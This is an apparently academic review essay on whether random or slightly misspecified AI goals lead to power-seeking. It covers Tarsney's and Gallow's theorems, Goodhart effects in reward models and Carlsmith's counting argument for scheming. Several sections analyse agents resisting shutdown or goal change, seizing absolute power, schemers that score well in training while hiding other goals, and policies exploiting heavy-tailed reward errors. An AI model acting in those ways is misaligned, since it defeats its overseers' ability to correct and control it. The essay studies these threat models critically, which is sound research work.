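The theorems about reward functions mostly concern agents that collect a reward at every step. Tarsney wanted a result that assumes less about what an agent values and what situations it faces. He looked for conclusions that hold under every weighting of possible goals that someone who doesn't know the agent's goals could reasonably adopt.

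### Random agents and their options

Tarsney's agents move through a decision tree whose branching points are either choices or chance events with known probabilities. Every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes (at least three), and the agent's goal is a utility function over those outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power, in his sense, if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

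A reasonable weighting must meet the three conditions mentioned earlier. *Symmetry* between outcomes and *regularity* (every region with any volume gets some probability) reflect ignorance of what the agent wants. *Non-uniformity* gives complete indifference zero probability, because a system with no preferences has, in effect, no goals.

A "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a weighting like this. It maximises expected utility and chooses at random between equally good options.

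Tarsney then considers an agent that must choose between two positions, one of which we rank as more powerful. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if, under every weighting that meets the three conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position under every such weighting, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1 under every such weighting.

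### When one position includes another

Suppose an agent can get *a* or *b* in one position, and *a*, *b* or *c* in a second. If it likes *c* best, it chooses the second position. Otherwise it can get its favourite in either, so it picks between them at random. If no two outcomes have the same utility, *c* is the favourite one-third of the time by symmetry, so the agent chooses the second position with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. If ties are common, this probability can be barely above one half.

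Tarsney proves that if one set of lotteries contains all of another set and more, the larger set is more likely to be chosen under every reasonable weighting. For any lottery found only in the larger set, some utility functions rank it above everything in the smaller one. Small changes to those functions don't affect this ranking, so they fill a region with nonzero volume, and regularity gives that region nonzero probability. No agent prefers the smaller set, because the larger one contains everything in it.

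The result is stronger if a position expands the agent's options in every direction. Suppose that in the weaker position, each of the three outcomes has a probability of 1/3 whatever the agent does. In the stronger position, the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the others. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 expects about 0.53 in the weaker position and 0.65 in the stronger one. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes also gains, so a random agent chooses the stronger position with probability 1.

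Such an agent will also take some risk to get there. If failure leads to its worst outcome, the agent in this example will try as long as the probability of failure is below about 18 per cent. The limit is about 11 per cent for an agent with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, and 33 per cent for one with utilities of 1, 0 and 0.

Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate some familiar claims about instrumental convergence. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power. Free information can't remove options, because the agent can ignore it. Money or energy would expand an agent's options in every direction if it helped with every possible goal, though Tarsney admits this is quite an idealisation. He also concedes that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one set of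 lotteries will rarely include another.

Neither of these proofs uses symmetry, so the results would apply even to goals that developers had chosen carefully, such as curing malaria, and they don't depend on the sampling premise the way a count of goals does. But they assume that the agent doesn't care how it reaches an outcome. If it cares whether it obeys an order to shut down, then "malaria cured after obeying" and "malaria cured after disobeying" are different outcomes. Disobeying rules out the first, so neither choice offers all the lotteries that the other does. Tarsney similarly accepts that if agents might have a strong aversion to seeking power, no ranking would be absolutely convergent.

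### When one position includes a relabelled copy

In the earlier example of the two doors, the right-hand door offers a relabelled copy of the outcome behind the left-hand door, plus another option, but not that outcome itself. Tarsney uses symmetry to compare such positions, as the theorems about orbits do, but the results are weaker.

A position whose options include a relabelled copy of another's is always at least as likely to be a random agent's choice, but it isn't always more likely. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is the lottery from going up with *a* and *b* swapped, so going down offers a copy of that lottery and an extra option. But an agent goes up if it prefers *a* to *b* and down if it prefers *b* to *a*. These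 preferences are equally likely, and the extra option appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it.

Suppose one position offers a relabelled copy of another's options, plus some room to adjust them in every direction. A random agent is more likely to choose the adjustable position, but not certain to. For example, a fixed lottery gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. An adjustable lottery starts at 20, 60 and 20 per cent, but the agent can move up to 3 percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that likes *a* and *b* equally, and *c* less, prefers the adjustable lottery. So does an agent that likes *a* very slightly more than *b*, and agents like this are why the adjustable lottery is the more likely choice overall. An agent that strongly prefers *a* still takes the fixed lottery.

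### Positions that no ranking can compare

These methods leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that this is unavoidable, because no ranking that covers every pair can be even weakly convergent.

Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent can be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each position for two kinds of agent.

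| Agent | Utilities of the four outcomes | Rule one out | Boost one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Easy-to-please agents mainly want to avoid one bad outcome, while hard-to-please agents want the best possible chance of one good outcome. A weighting can put 99 per cent of its probability on easy-to-please agents and still be symmetric, as long as each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one. If it spreads the other 1 per cent over all utility functions, it is also regular. A random agent then chooses to rule out an outcome at least 99 per cent of the time. If the weighting instead puts 99 per cent on hard-to-please agents, a random agent chooses to boost an outcome at least 99 per cent of the time. So neither position ranks higher under every symmetric, regular weighting.

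With four outcomes, an agent prefers to rule one out if the gap in utility between its two worst outcomes is larger than the gap between its two best. If the utilities are independent and uniform, each gap is equally likely to be the larger, so the agent chooses each position half the time. But calling the positions equally powerful would be wrong under both of the 99 per cent weightings. Tarsney considers measuring power as the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. This average is about 0.65 for both positions.

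### Absolute power

The theory is most useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent in this position can choose any possible lottery, so the position is at least as good as any other for every agent, and the incompleteness of the rankings doesn't matter.

Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power. Suppose an agent's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst 0, and it can bring about any outcome it chooses with a probability of 97 per cent. Its expected utility is then at least 0.97, so it prefers this power to any position with an expected utility below 0.97. But an agent that likes every outcome equally except one, and can already rule that one out, has an expected utility of 1 and no reason to want more power.

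The prediction also becomes less certain if an attempt to gain power could fail. Suppose each of the four outcomes has a probability of 1/4 if the agent does nothing, and a failed attempt leads to the agent's worst outcome. A hard-to-please agent will try to seize absolute power if its chance of success is above 25 per cent, but an easy-to-please agent will try only if its chance is above 75 per cent. Tarsney expects us to learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about AI agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and seeking more of it is risky.

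Power in this sense also doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all of whom would give way to anyone who asked for a different topping, so each of them has absolute power over the order. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks a similar question about a superintelligent agent called Sia, but uses a more specific weighting. Sia's desires assign a value to each possible world, meaning an entire history of the universe. Gallow assumes that these values have the same average, and that each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. He also assumes they are independent, so knowing how much Sia values some worlds gives no information about how much she values others.

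When Sia has only two acts to choose from, she is equally likely to prefer either. Reversing her desires, so that values above the average become equally far below it and vice versa, also reverses her preference between the acts. Under Gallow's assumptions, the reversed desires are just as likely as the originals.

This only appears to conflict with Tarsney's results. Gallow's worlds usually include a record of what Sia did. When they do, two different acts never lead to the same world, so neither act's lotteries can include the other's. He argues that including this record is more realistic. For example, if Sia wants to calculate digits of pi, she may not want to pause to turn humans into raw materials.

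With more than two acts, Gallow looks for "biases". Sia has a bias towards an act if the probability that she chooses it is above 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of acts available. She may still be unlikely to choose it. He finds three biases:

- *Leaving less to chance.* Suppose one act will definitely lead to a particular world, while each of two others will lead to one of four worlds with equal probability. Averaging four independent values makes extreme results less common, so the certain act is more likely to be the best (and also the worst). If the values follow the same normal distribution, it is best about 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 30 per cent.
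- *Keeping her desires.* Suppose Sia can choose between *a* and *b* later if she keeps her present desires, but will definitely choose *a* if she changes them. She then compares one possible world with the better of two others. If all three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.
- *Having more choices later.* Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of five days and must take one of them. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite, so under the same assumption she waits 80 per cent of the time.

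Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. A bias towards having more choices can even conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Many plans start with a round of roulette and only one doesn't, so other things being equal she is more likely to play. Gallow adds that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. He would find it useful to be a billionaire, but doesn't think becoming one is worth the time.

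### Do these models include gaining resources?

In an online discussion of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of the paper, one commenter objected that none of his models included an action like gaining resources, which puts an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which Sia can change slightly at each of a million steps. She can also start by improving her technology, which makes her later changes ten times larger. The commenter expected most random desires to favour improving the technology first.

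Gallow replied that he was trying to prove results about every possible decision, not about a particular model. If Sia chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, then for any two plans, she is equally likely to prefer either one. He wasn't sure what she would do in the proposed world. More plans might start with an action that leads to further choices, but their results might also be less predictable, and the two biases would then work against each other.

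The commenter answered that comparing two complete plans doesn't show how Sia is likely to start. Suppose three plans begin with better technology and one doesn't, and each is equally likely to be the best. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to beat the other, but there is a three-quarters chance that the best plan begins with better technology. The commenter is right, and Gallow's own argument that Sia is biased towards having more choices depends on the same kind of count.

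However, the commenter wanted the better technology to make changes larger without making more of them available. Under the independence assumption, Sia's value for each world is unrelated to her value for similar ones, so a large change is no more likely to please her than a small one. If she instead values similar worlds similarly, larger changes let her reach worlds that are much better by her standards, so better technology is more likely to be worth having.

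Other commenters rejected independence because it implies, for example, that knowing how much Sia values a world with a million paperclips doesn't help us predict how much she values a world with one more. Gallow's result about two acts holds without independence, as long as any set of desires is as likely as the same set with every preference reversed. The other results are less secure. If an uncertain act could lead only to similar worlds, Sia may value them almost equally, and the bias against leaving things to chance could largely disappear.

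### Useful compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a problem that no choice of weighting can solve. Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources "promotes" almost any goal. A natural reading is that acquiring them makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this leaves open what the comparison is with.

On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get a job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. On another account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than if the agent hadn't done it. In a second case, an email to either the head of department or the dean would guarantee Artie the job,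 and he will write to one if he doesn't write to the other. Writing to the head of department then makes no difference to his chances, even though it guarantees success.

Sharadin prefers to say that an action promotes a goal relative to an alternative action. Writing to the head of department promotes Artie's goal relative to writing to the college president, who would turn him down, but not relative to writing to the dean. The claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Earning money might promote this goal relative to sitting still, but not relative to going straight to the shop with money the agent already has.

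Sharadin concludes that Bostrom's argument fails on this account of promotion and on a rival one, based on how well an action fits a goal. His point about alternatives is a good objection to sweeping claims about resources, but it doesn't affect Tarsney's theorems, which always compare two specific positions. To apply those theorems to a real AI, though, we would need to know what else it could do.

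### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In 2025, a group of philosophers challenged it with an argument called the timing problem. Instrumental rationality requires us to take the necessary means to our goals. Suppose a painter needs two days to paint a wall blue. She works on it all Monday, gives up the goal that evening, and does nothing on Tuesday. So there is apparently no time when she has the goal and fails to pursue it.

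Critics reply that she was irrational on Monday evening, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and needed to keep the goal to achieve that. Defenders of the argument answer that once she has given up the goal, failing to achieve it no longer counts against her.

The two sides disagree about which goal an agent should use to judge the future. If it judges the whole future by its present goal, it has a reason to keep that goal. If it judges each moment by the goal it will have at that moment, it may have no such reason, and might even do best to adopt a goal that is very easy to achieve. Gallow's Sia uses her present desires, as standard expected utility theory requires, so the critics are right about agents like her. Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change, so his theorems don't apply to this question. The defenders claim only that giving up a goal isn't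 irrational, so an AI could still keep its goals for other reasons, such as a disposition acquired in training.

### What depends on the weighting

Tarsney's results need different assumptions about the weighting:

- **No symmetry needed.** A random agent always chooses a position that expands its options in every direction, provided that complete indifference has a probability of zero. If the weighting is also regular, the agent is more likely than not to choose any strictly larger set of lotteries.
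- **Symmetry needed.** An agent is at least as likely to choose a position that includes a relabelled copy of another. It is more likely to if the position expands on that copy in every direction and the weighting is also regular.
- **More than symmetry needed.** The three conditions don't generally determine *how much* more likely a choice is, or how much risk an agent will take to gain power. They also don't settle choices like the one between ruling out an outcome and boosting one. Gallow's biases need further assumptions too, including independence for most of his calculations.

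Symmetry is an assumption that can fail when outcomes are duplicated or when we know how an agent got its goals. In the two-door example, if training makes *a* four times as likely to be an agent's favourite as either *b* or *c*, the left-hand door is best for two-thirds of agents rather than one-third. One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only weighting that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training produces. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random.

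## Do most small errors in a goal lead to disaster?

The theorems about random agents don't account for what developers intend. Developers will try to give an AI human values, or at least a goal that serves those values, and they will probably get it slightly wrong. If most small errors are disastrous, an AI could be dangerous even when its goal is close to the one its developers intended.

This worry often rests on two claims. *Value fragility* is the claim that if we change human values slightly, the outcome that best satisfies the altered goal will usually have little or no value. *Extremal Goodhart* is the claim that a proxy, meaning a measure that stands in for what someone really wants, stops tracking value in outcomes where it scores extremely high, even if it tracks value in ordinary ones. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law is roughly that a measure becomes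 less useful once people aim at it.

The claim that most of a proxy's high-scoring outcomes are bad does not imply that the highest-scoring one is bad, or vice versa. For example, 999 of the top 1,000 outcomes could be worthless while the highest-scoring one is good, and a perfect optimiser would pick the good one. It is also possible for the highest-scoring outcome to be terrible when the other 999 are good.

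The original statements of both claims were also more cautious than "most". Manheim and Garrabrant write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) only that worlds in which a proxy takes an extreme value "may be very different" from those where people observed the relationship. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so its highest readings go with more damage than the lower ones would suggest. Yudkowsky writes in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible single blow would.

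### Leaving a value out

Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one component of human values and keeps the rest. A mind without boredom might replay a single ideal experience forever. A mind that values the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, might give itself the feeling. A mind that doesn't value conscious experience might fill the universe with achievements that nobody enjoys, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values where losing any one would eliminate most of the future's expected value. The wiki entry *complexity of value* compares such a loss to dialling nine out of ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

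Phone numbers are unusual, though, because every wrong digit is equally bad. A thermostat set one degree too high makes the room only slightly too warm. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a component of human values, such as boredom, entirely, which gives little evidence about smaller errors. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal. But image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now that AI systems learn from large amounts of data.

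A small calculation shows how much the type of error matters. Suppose the value of the future is the product of four quantities, so it is worthless if any of them is zero. Suppose also that limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The best possible future has 5 of each, for a value of 625.

- An AI whose goal leaves out the fourth quantity will spend nothing on it, so the value of the future is zero.
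- An AI whose goal includes all four, but gives the first an exponent of 1.1 instead of 1, will choose about 5.18 of the first and 4.94 of each of the others. The value is then about 624.

The same values are therefore fragile if we omit one of them and robust if we weight one slightly wrongly.

The damage from small errors also has a general limit. Suppose an AI's goal assigns every outcome a value within 1 point of its true value. The AI may overrate its favourite outcome by up to 1 point and underrate the best one by up to 1 point, so its choice is at most 2 points worse than the best. For a disaster to happen, the goal must be badly wrong about at least one outcome. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is badly wrong about a future of endless repetition, even though it might agree with us about almost any ordinary day. So small errors can lead to disaster only if "small" means small in ordinary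 cases. Developers can check a goal against ordinary cases, but a powerful AI might bring about kinds of outcomes that nobody has checked.

*Value is Fragile* makes one explicit claim about a majority, that the "vast majority" of possible expected utility maximisers would explore only briefly, then repeat the best option they had found. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a thread of comments on the essay, one reader objects that "vast majority" needs an appropriate measure, and another asks for a specified way of listing the possible utility functions. A comment defending the essay compares hoping for a good future to hoping that a random lottery ticket will win: "big space, small target, poor aim". The first two parts describe the space of goals, but "poor aim" is an assumption about how goals are picked from that space. Grace's point about faces is that AI systems trained on enough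 human data may aim quite well.

### When an omitted value costs resources

The example above used a product, so losing one component ruined everything by assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when this happens in a more general model. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Increasing any attribute uses up a shared, limited resource. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes the proxy's score.

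In one of their examples, the designer of a system that recommends online content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, and again the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls, returning to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7 and ending at about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. So the system helps at first and then makes things worse than when it started, but the loss is modest because the omitted attributes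 can't fall any further.

The loss can be much greater if attributes can fall without limit. Suppose there are two attributes, clicks and well-being, each measured from its present level, so both start at zero. The system can increase one only by reducing the other by the same amount. An attribute at level *s* subtracts 2⁻*ˢ* from utility, so each unit gained halves the amount subtracted and each unit lost doubles it. Utility starts at −2. If the system moves one unit from well-being to clicks, utility falls to −2.5. After ten units it is about −1,024, and after twenty it is below −1 million. But if well-being can't fall below −3, utility can't fall below about −8.

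Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two general conditions under which optimising *any* proxy that leaves out an attribute will eventually push utility below whatever level we name. The first is roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Technically, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact (closed and bounded). The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

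When the first condition holds, it is usually because of diminishing returns. It holds if the utility we gain per unit of resource never rises as an attribute grows, and eventually shrinks towards zero. Total utility and total resource use must also be sums across attributes, and each extra unit of an attribute must always use at least some fixed amount of resources. If every unit of clicks and well-being were instead worth the same amount, however much we had of each, moving resources between them would not change our total utility.

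This theorem covers every proxy that omits an attribute, so it doesn't need a weighting over possible goals. But it doesn't cover a proxy that includes all the attributes and weights some of them slightly wrongly. It also assumes that every attribute competes for resources. People may care what a constellation is called, but a system whose proxy omits constellations has no reason to rename one unless doing so helps it with something else. An omitted value is most at risk when satisfying it uses energy, space or attention that the AI could use for something its goal includes.

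The paper also examines two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is difficult in practice, because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep updating the proxy so that it includes the attributes where extra resources would do the most good. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and doesn't interfere with the updates.

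### How hard the AI selects

The errors discussed so far are systematic, but errors can also be random, so that some outcomes score above their true value by chance. Selecting for a high score then also selects for errors that raise the score, a problem Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart.

Suppose an outcome's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An outcome that scores 6 then has an expected value of 3, because the value and the error contribute equally on average. Each extra point of score adds half a point of expected value, or a tenth of a point if the error has nine times the variance of the value. High-scoring outcomes therefore tend to be worse than their scores suggest, but this isn't dangerous, since selecting harder still finds better outcomes on average. *Embedded Agency*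 (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because we can use Bayes' theorem to correct for the expected error.

The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, for any *x* above 1, and the value is still normally distributed. The table shows the average value of outcomes that score at or above a given cutoff.

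| Lowest score we accept | Average value with normal error | Average value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

One error in 1,000 is larger than 10, but fewer than one outcome in 10²³ has a value above 10. So when the error is heavy-tailed, almost every outcome with a very high score has that score because of a large error, and its value is about the same as that of an outcome picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the error and the value both follow power laws and the error has the thicker tail, value and score are negatively correlated among the top scores, as in the last column of the table.

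"Catastrophic" here means only that selection does no better than choosing at random. How bad that is depends on what we are selecting from. A random choice among a chatbot's usual answers gives us an ordinary answer, while a random choice among all physically possible arrangements of matter would almost certainly give us one with no life. Value can also have a much heavier tail than the error, as it might when a few inventions are worth far more than all the others. In that case, almost all of a very high score is real value.

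The assumption that error is independent of value also matters. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, selecting hard enough leads to outcomes of unlimited expected value if the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit. They also describe a case without independence, in which outcomes of ordinary value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 and all other outcomes have no error. The highest scores then nearly always belong to ordinary outcomes with large errors, even though the errors have light tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) therefore formalises the problem without assuming independence.

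This helps to answer Grace's argument about faces. An image generator produces typical faces, and *Embedded Agency* points out that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, whereas "optimizing too hard" leads away from them. Grace mentions once seeing a generated face made of neon green goo. If a generator produces one of these in every million images, hardly anyone will notice. But a system that searches for the image that scores highest as a face will pick the goo every time if its scoring rule ranks the goo highest. A learned goal's error rate on typical outcomes is therefore poor evidence about an AI that searches for the best outcome, but good evidence about one that behaves much like its training examples.

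### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers first use human judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed.

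If the scores are heavy-tailed, this penalty may offer little protection. Suppose 1 in a billion of the original model's answers scores above 1,000. A new model could give such answers once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 1 or more, but its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.013. If 1 in a billion billion of the original's answers scores above a million, a model that gave such answers once in a million attempts would achieve a similar gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. In both cases, nearly all the answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that some model of this kind can reach any average score with as small a penalty as we like.

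The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence will more likely both keep growing, in which case the answers may improve too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level. They note that capping rewards would prevent the problem but could cause others. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid huge losses.

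They also tested two open reward models, the larger with about 7 billion parameters, by having them score tens of thousands of texts. Some texts were made of random tokens (words or parts of words) and others were written by a language model. The scores mostly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, although one of the tests with random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. If the language model had given the best of these 1 per cent of the time, its average score would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is the opposite of the pattern in the theorem. But they put the number of possible texts at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰, far too many to search, so they couldn't rule out that some have extreme scores.

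The reward models may have been unsafe to optimise against even if their errors were light-tailed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that optimising too far against a small reward model makes answers worse. This shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely weren't independent, because the features that the reward models overrated also made the answers worse. If they are right, the damage came more from the direction of the errors than from their size.

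### Human differences and green tea

Grace also objects that "human values" fill a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree to some extent after long reflection, and even one person could reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose goal falls inside that region would be no worse, on average, than letting other people's values decide the future. Grace concludes that imperfect alignment doesn't by itself imply disaster, because nobody knows how close an AI's goal must be to human values to avoid one.

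One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay starts from the same variation and draws the gloomier conclusion that even a future that preserved human morality could horrify some of us, though it would be better than a galaxy of paperclips. Grace answers that someone who believes this should worry about more general problems than AI. That is a fair reply to anyone who fears AI but would trust any human with the same power. But it doesn't show that differences between people are harmless under extreme optimisation. People with different values live together fairly well, but no one has ever been able to arrange the whole world to suit their own values, so we can infer little about what would happen if someone could.

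Thorstad describes an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, but there is no obvious reason to fear it. He argues that two more serious kinds of error could lead an AI to disempower humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI cares much too little about some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", the AI values something else so much that a feasible amount of that thing would outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

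Whether green tea could outweigh everything else in an AI's goal depends on how the goal is specified and how much tea the AI could produce. Suppose the AI counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1 billion points and each extra cup of tea as a gain of 0.001. Taking control is then worthwhile only if it leads to more than a trillion extra cups. An AI with access to a few tea plantations would leave people in charge, but one that could spread tea drinkers across many planets might not. If the total value of tea is capped at a million points, the AI will never take control for the sake of tea. If its goal omits human disempowerment, the AI has reason to take control for a single extra cup.

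Thorstad also doubts that training would produce such serious errors. In a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that modern systems understand instructions too well to follow them so literally.

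This is good evidence against the worry that a system will follow a badly written instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about final goals, because an instruction in a conversation isn't one, and because a system can understand ethics without caring about it, as Dung pointed out in reply to Müller and Cannon. Thorstad also argues that training systems in a wider range of situations makes their goals less likely to go wrong in new ones. This should reduce errors in situations like those in training, where most systems operate. It is less reassuring about an AI that could reshape the world, because such an AI could consider outcomes far outside its training.

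## Why did critics reject counting possible schemers?

Training a system in more varied situations reveals a wrong goal only if the system acts on that goal in some of them. A schemer would behave well in all of them, because it scores well in training whatever its final goal is. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) asks how likely training is to produce a schemer, and its counting argument became the most disputed of the arguments from "most possible goals".

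### The strict and hazy arguments

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, a stretch of activity that gets its own score. Carlsmith considers four kinds of model that might score highly:

- a model that wants gold coins in the episode for their own sake
- a model that wants something closely linked to those coins, and pursues it without thinking about training
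- a model that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which scores well in order to gain power for a goal beyond the episode.

The first three need fairly specific goals, but a schemer could have almost any goal that scheming would help it achieve. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers. According to the *strict counting argument*, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

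Carlsmith sets out the strict counting argument but doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select each individual model. Training may instead favour one whole class of models over another, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may well go to a Mexican restaurant even in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

Carlsmith adds that training might avoid producing a schemer even if schemer-like goals outnumbered other goals by 2¹⁰⁰ to one. If each training step can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. The ratio is invented, and the example doesn't show that those steps would remove schemer-like goals.

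The argument that persuades Carlsmith is the *hazy counting argument*. He reasons that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so we should assign substantial probability to that outcome unless we have a strong reason to think training won't select a schemer. The number of goals matters because it makes scheming more plausible than an oddly specific alternative, such as a model that scores well because it wants its developers to get a pay rise. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal.

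Carlsmith puts the overall chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and comes from fairly standard training on varied, long tasks. He bases this estimate on the whole report, not just the counting argument.

### The same argument applied to addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) responded with a parody. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Doing well on new examples requires computing a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. There are therefore more ways to overfit, so by Carlsmith's strict counting argument we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

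Their example comes from an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible answers. A function can pair any problem with any answer, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits.

The training set contained 992 problems. Fitting them perfectly fixes 992 answers and leaves 99,999,008 free, so the number of functions that fit still has about 430 million digits. Only one of these functions gets every sum right. If we picked one at random, giving each an equal chance, we would expect it to get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right. The share of functions that get more than half of the remaining problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate, but a rough estimate is one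 in 10 to the power of 185 million.

Yet the trained networks do generalise to new problems. If the counting argument were right, larger networks should also generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, most of them bad. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrower ones, and never worse, if developers scale the training settings appropriately.

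Networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. In one comparison, the resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent. The bad networks often have parameters close to those of the good ones, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

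This is a decisive objection to inferring what training will produce from what most possible functions do, but it is not direct evidence against scheming. An overfitting network gives wrong answers on a test set, while a schemer would give right answers until it saw a chance to gain power. Good test results can therefore rule out overfitting but not scheming.

### Why spread belief evenly over goals?

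Belrose and Pope's second objection is to the principle of indifference, which they think both of Carlsmith's arguments rely on. The principle seems to work for dice only because manufacturers design them to land evenly. If we spread our belief evenly over all the angles a falling die can turn to, we would wrongly expect it to come to rest on a corner fairly often.

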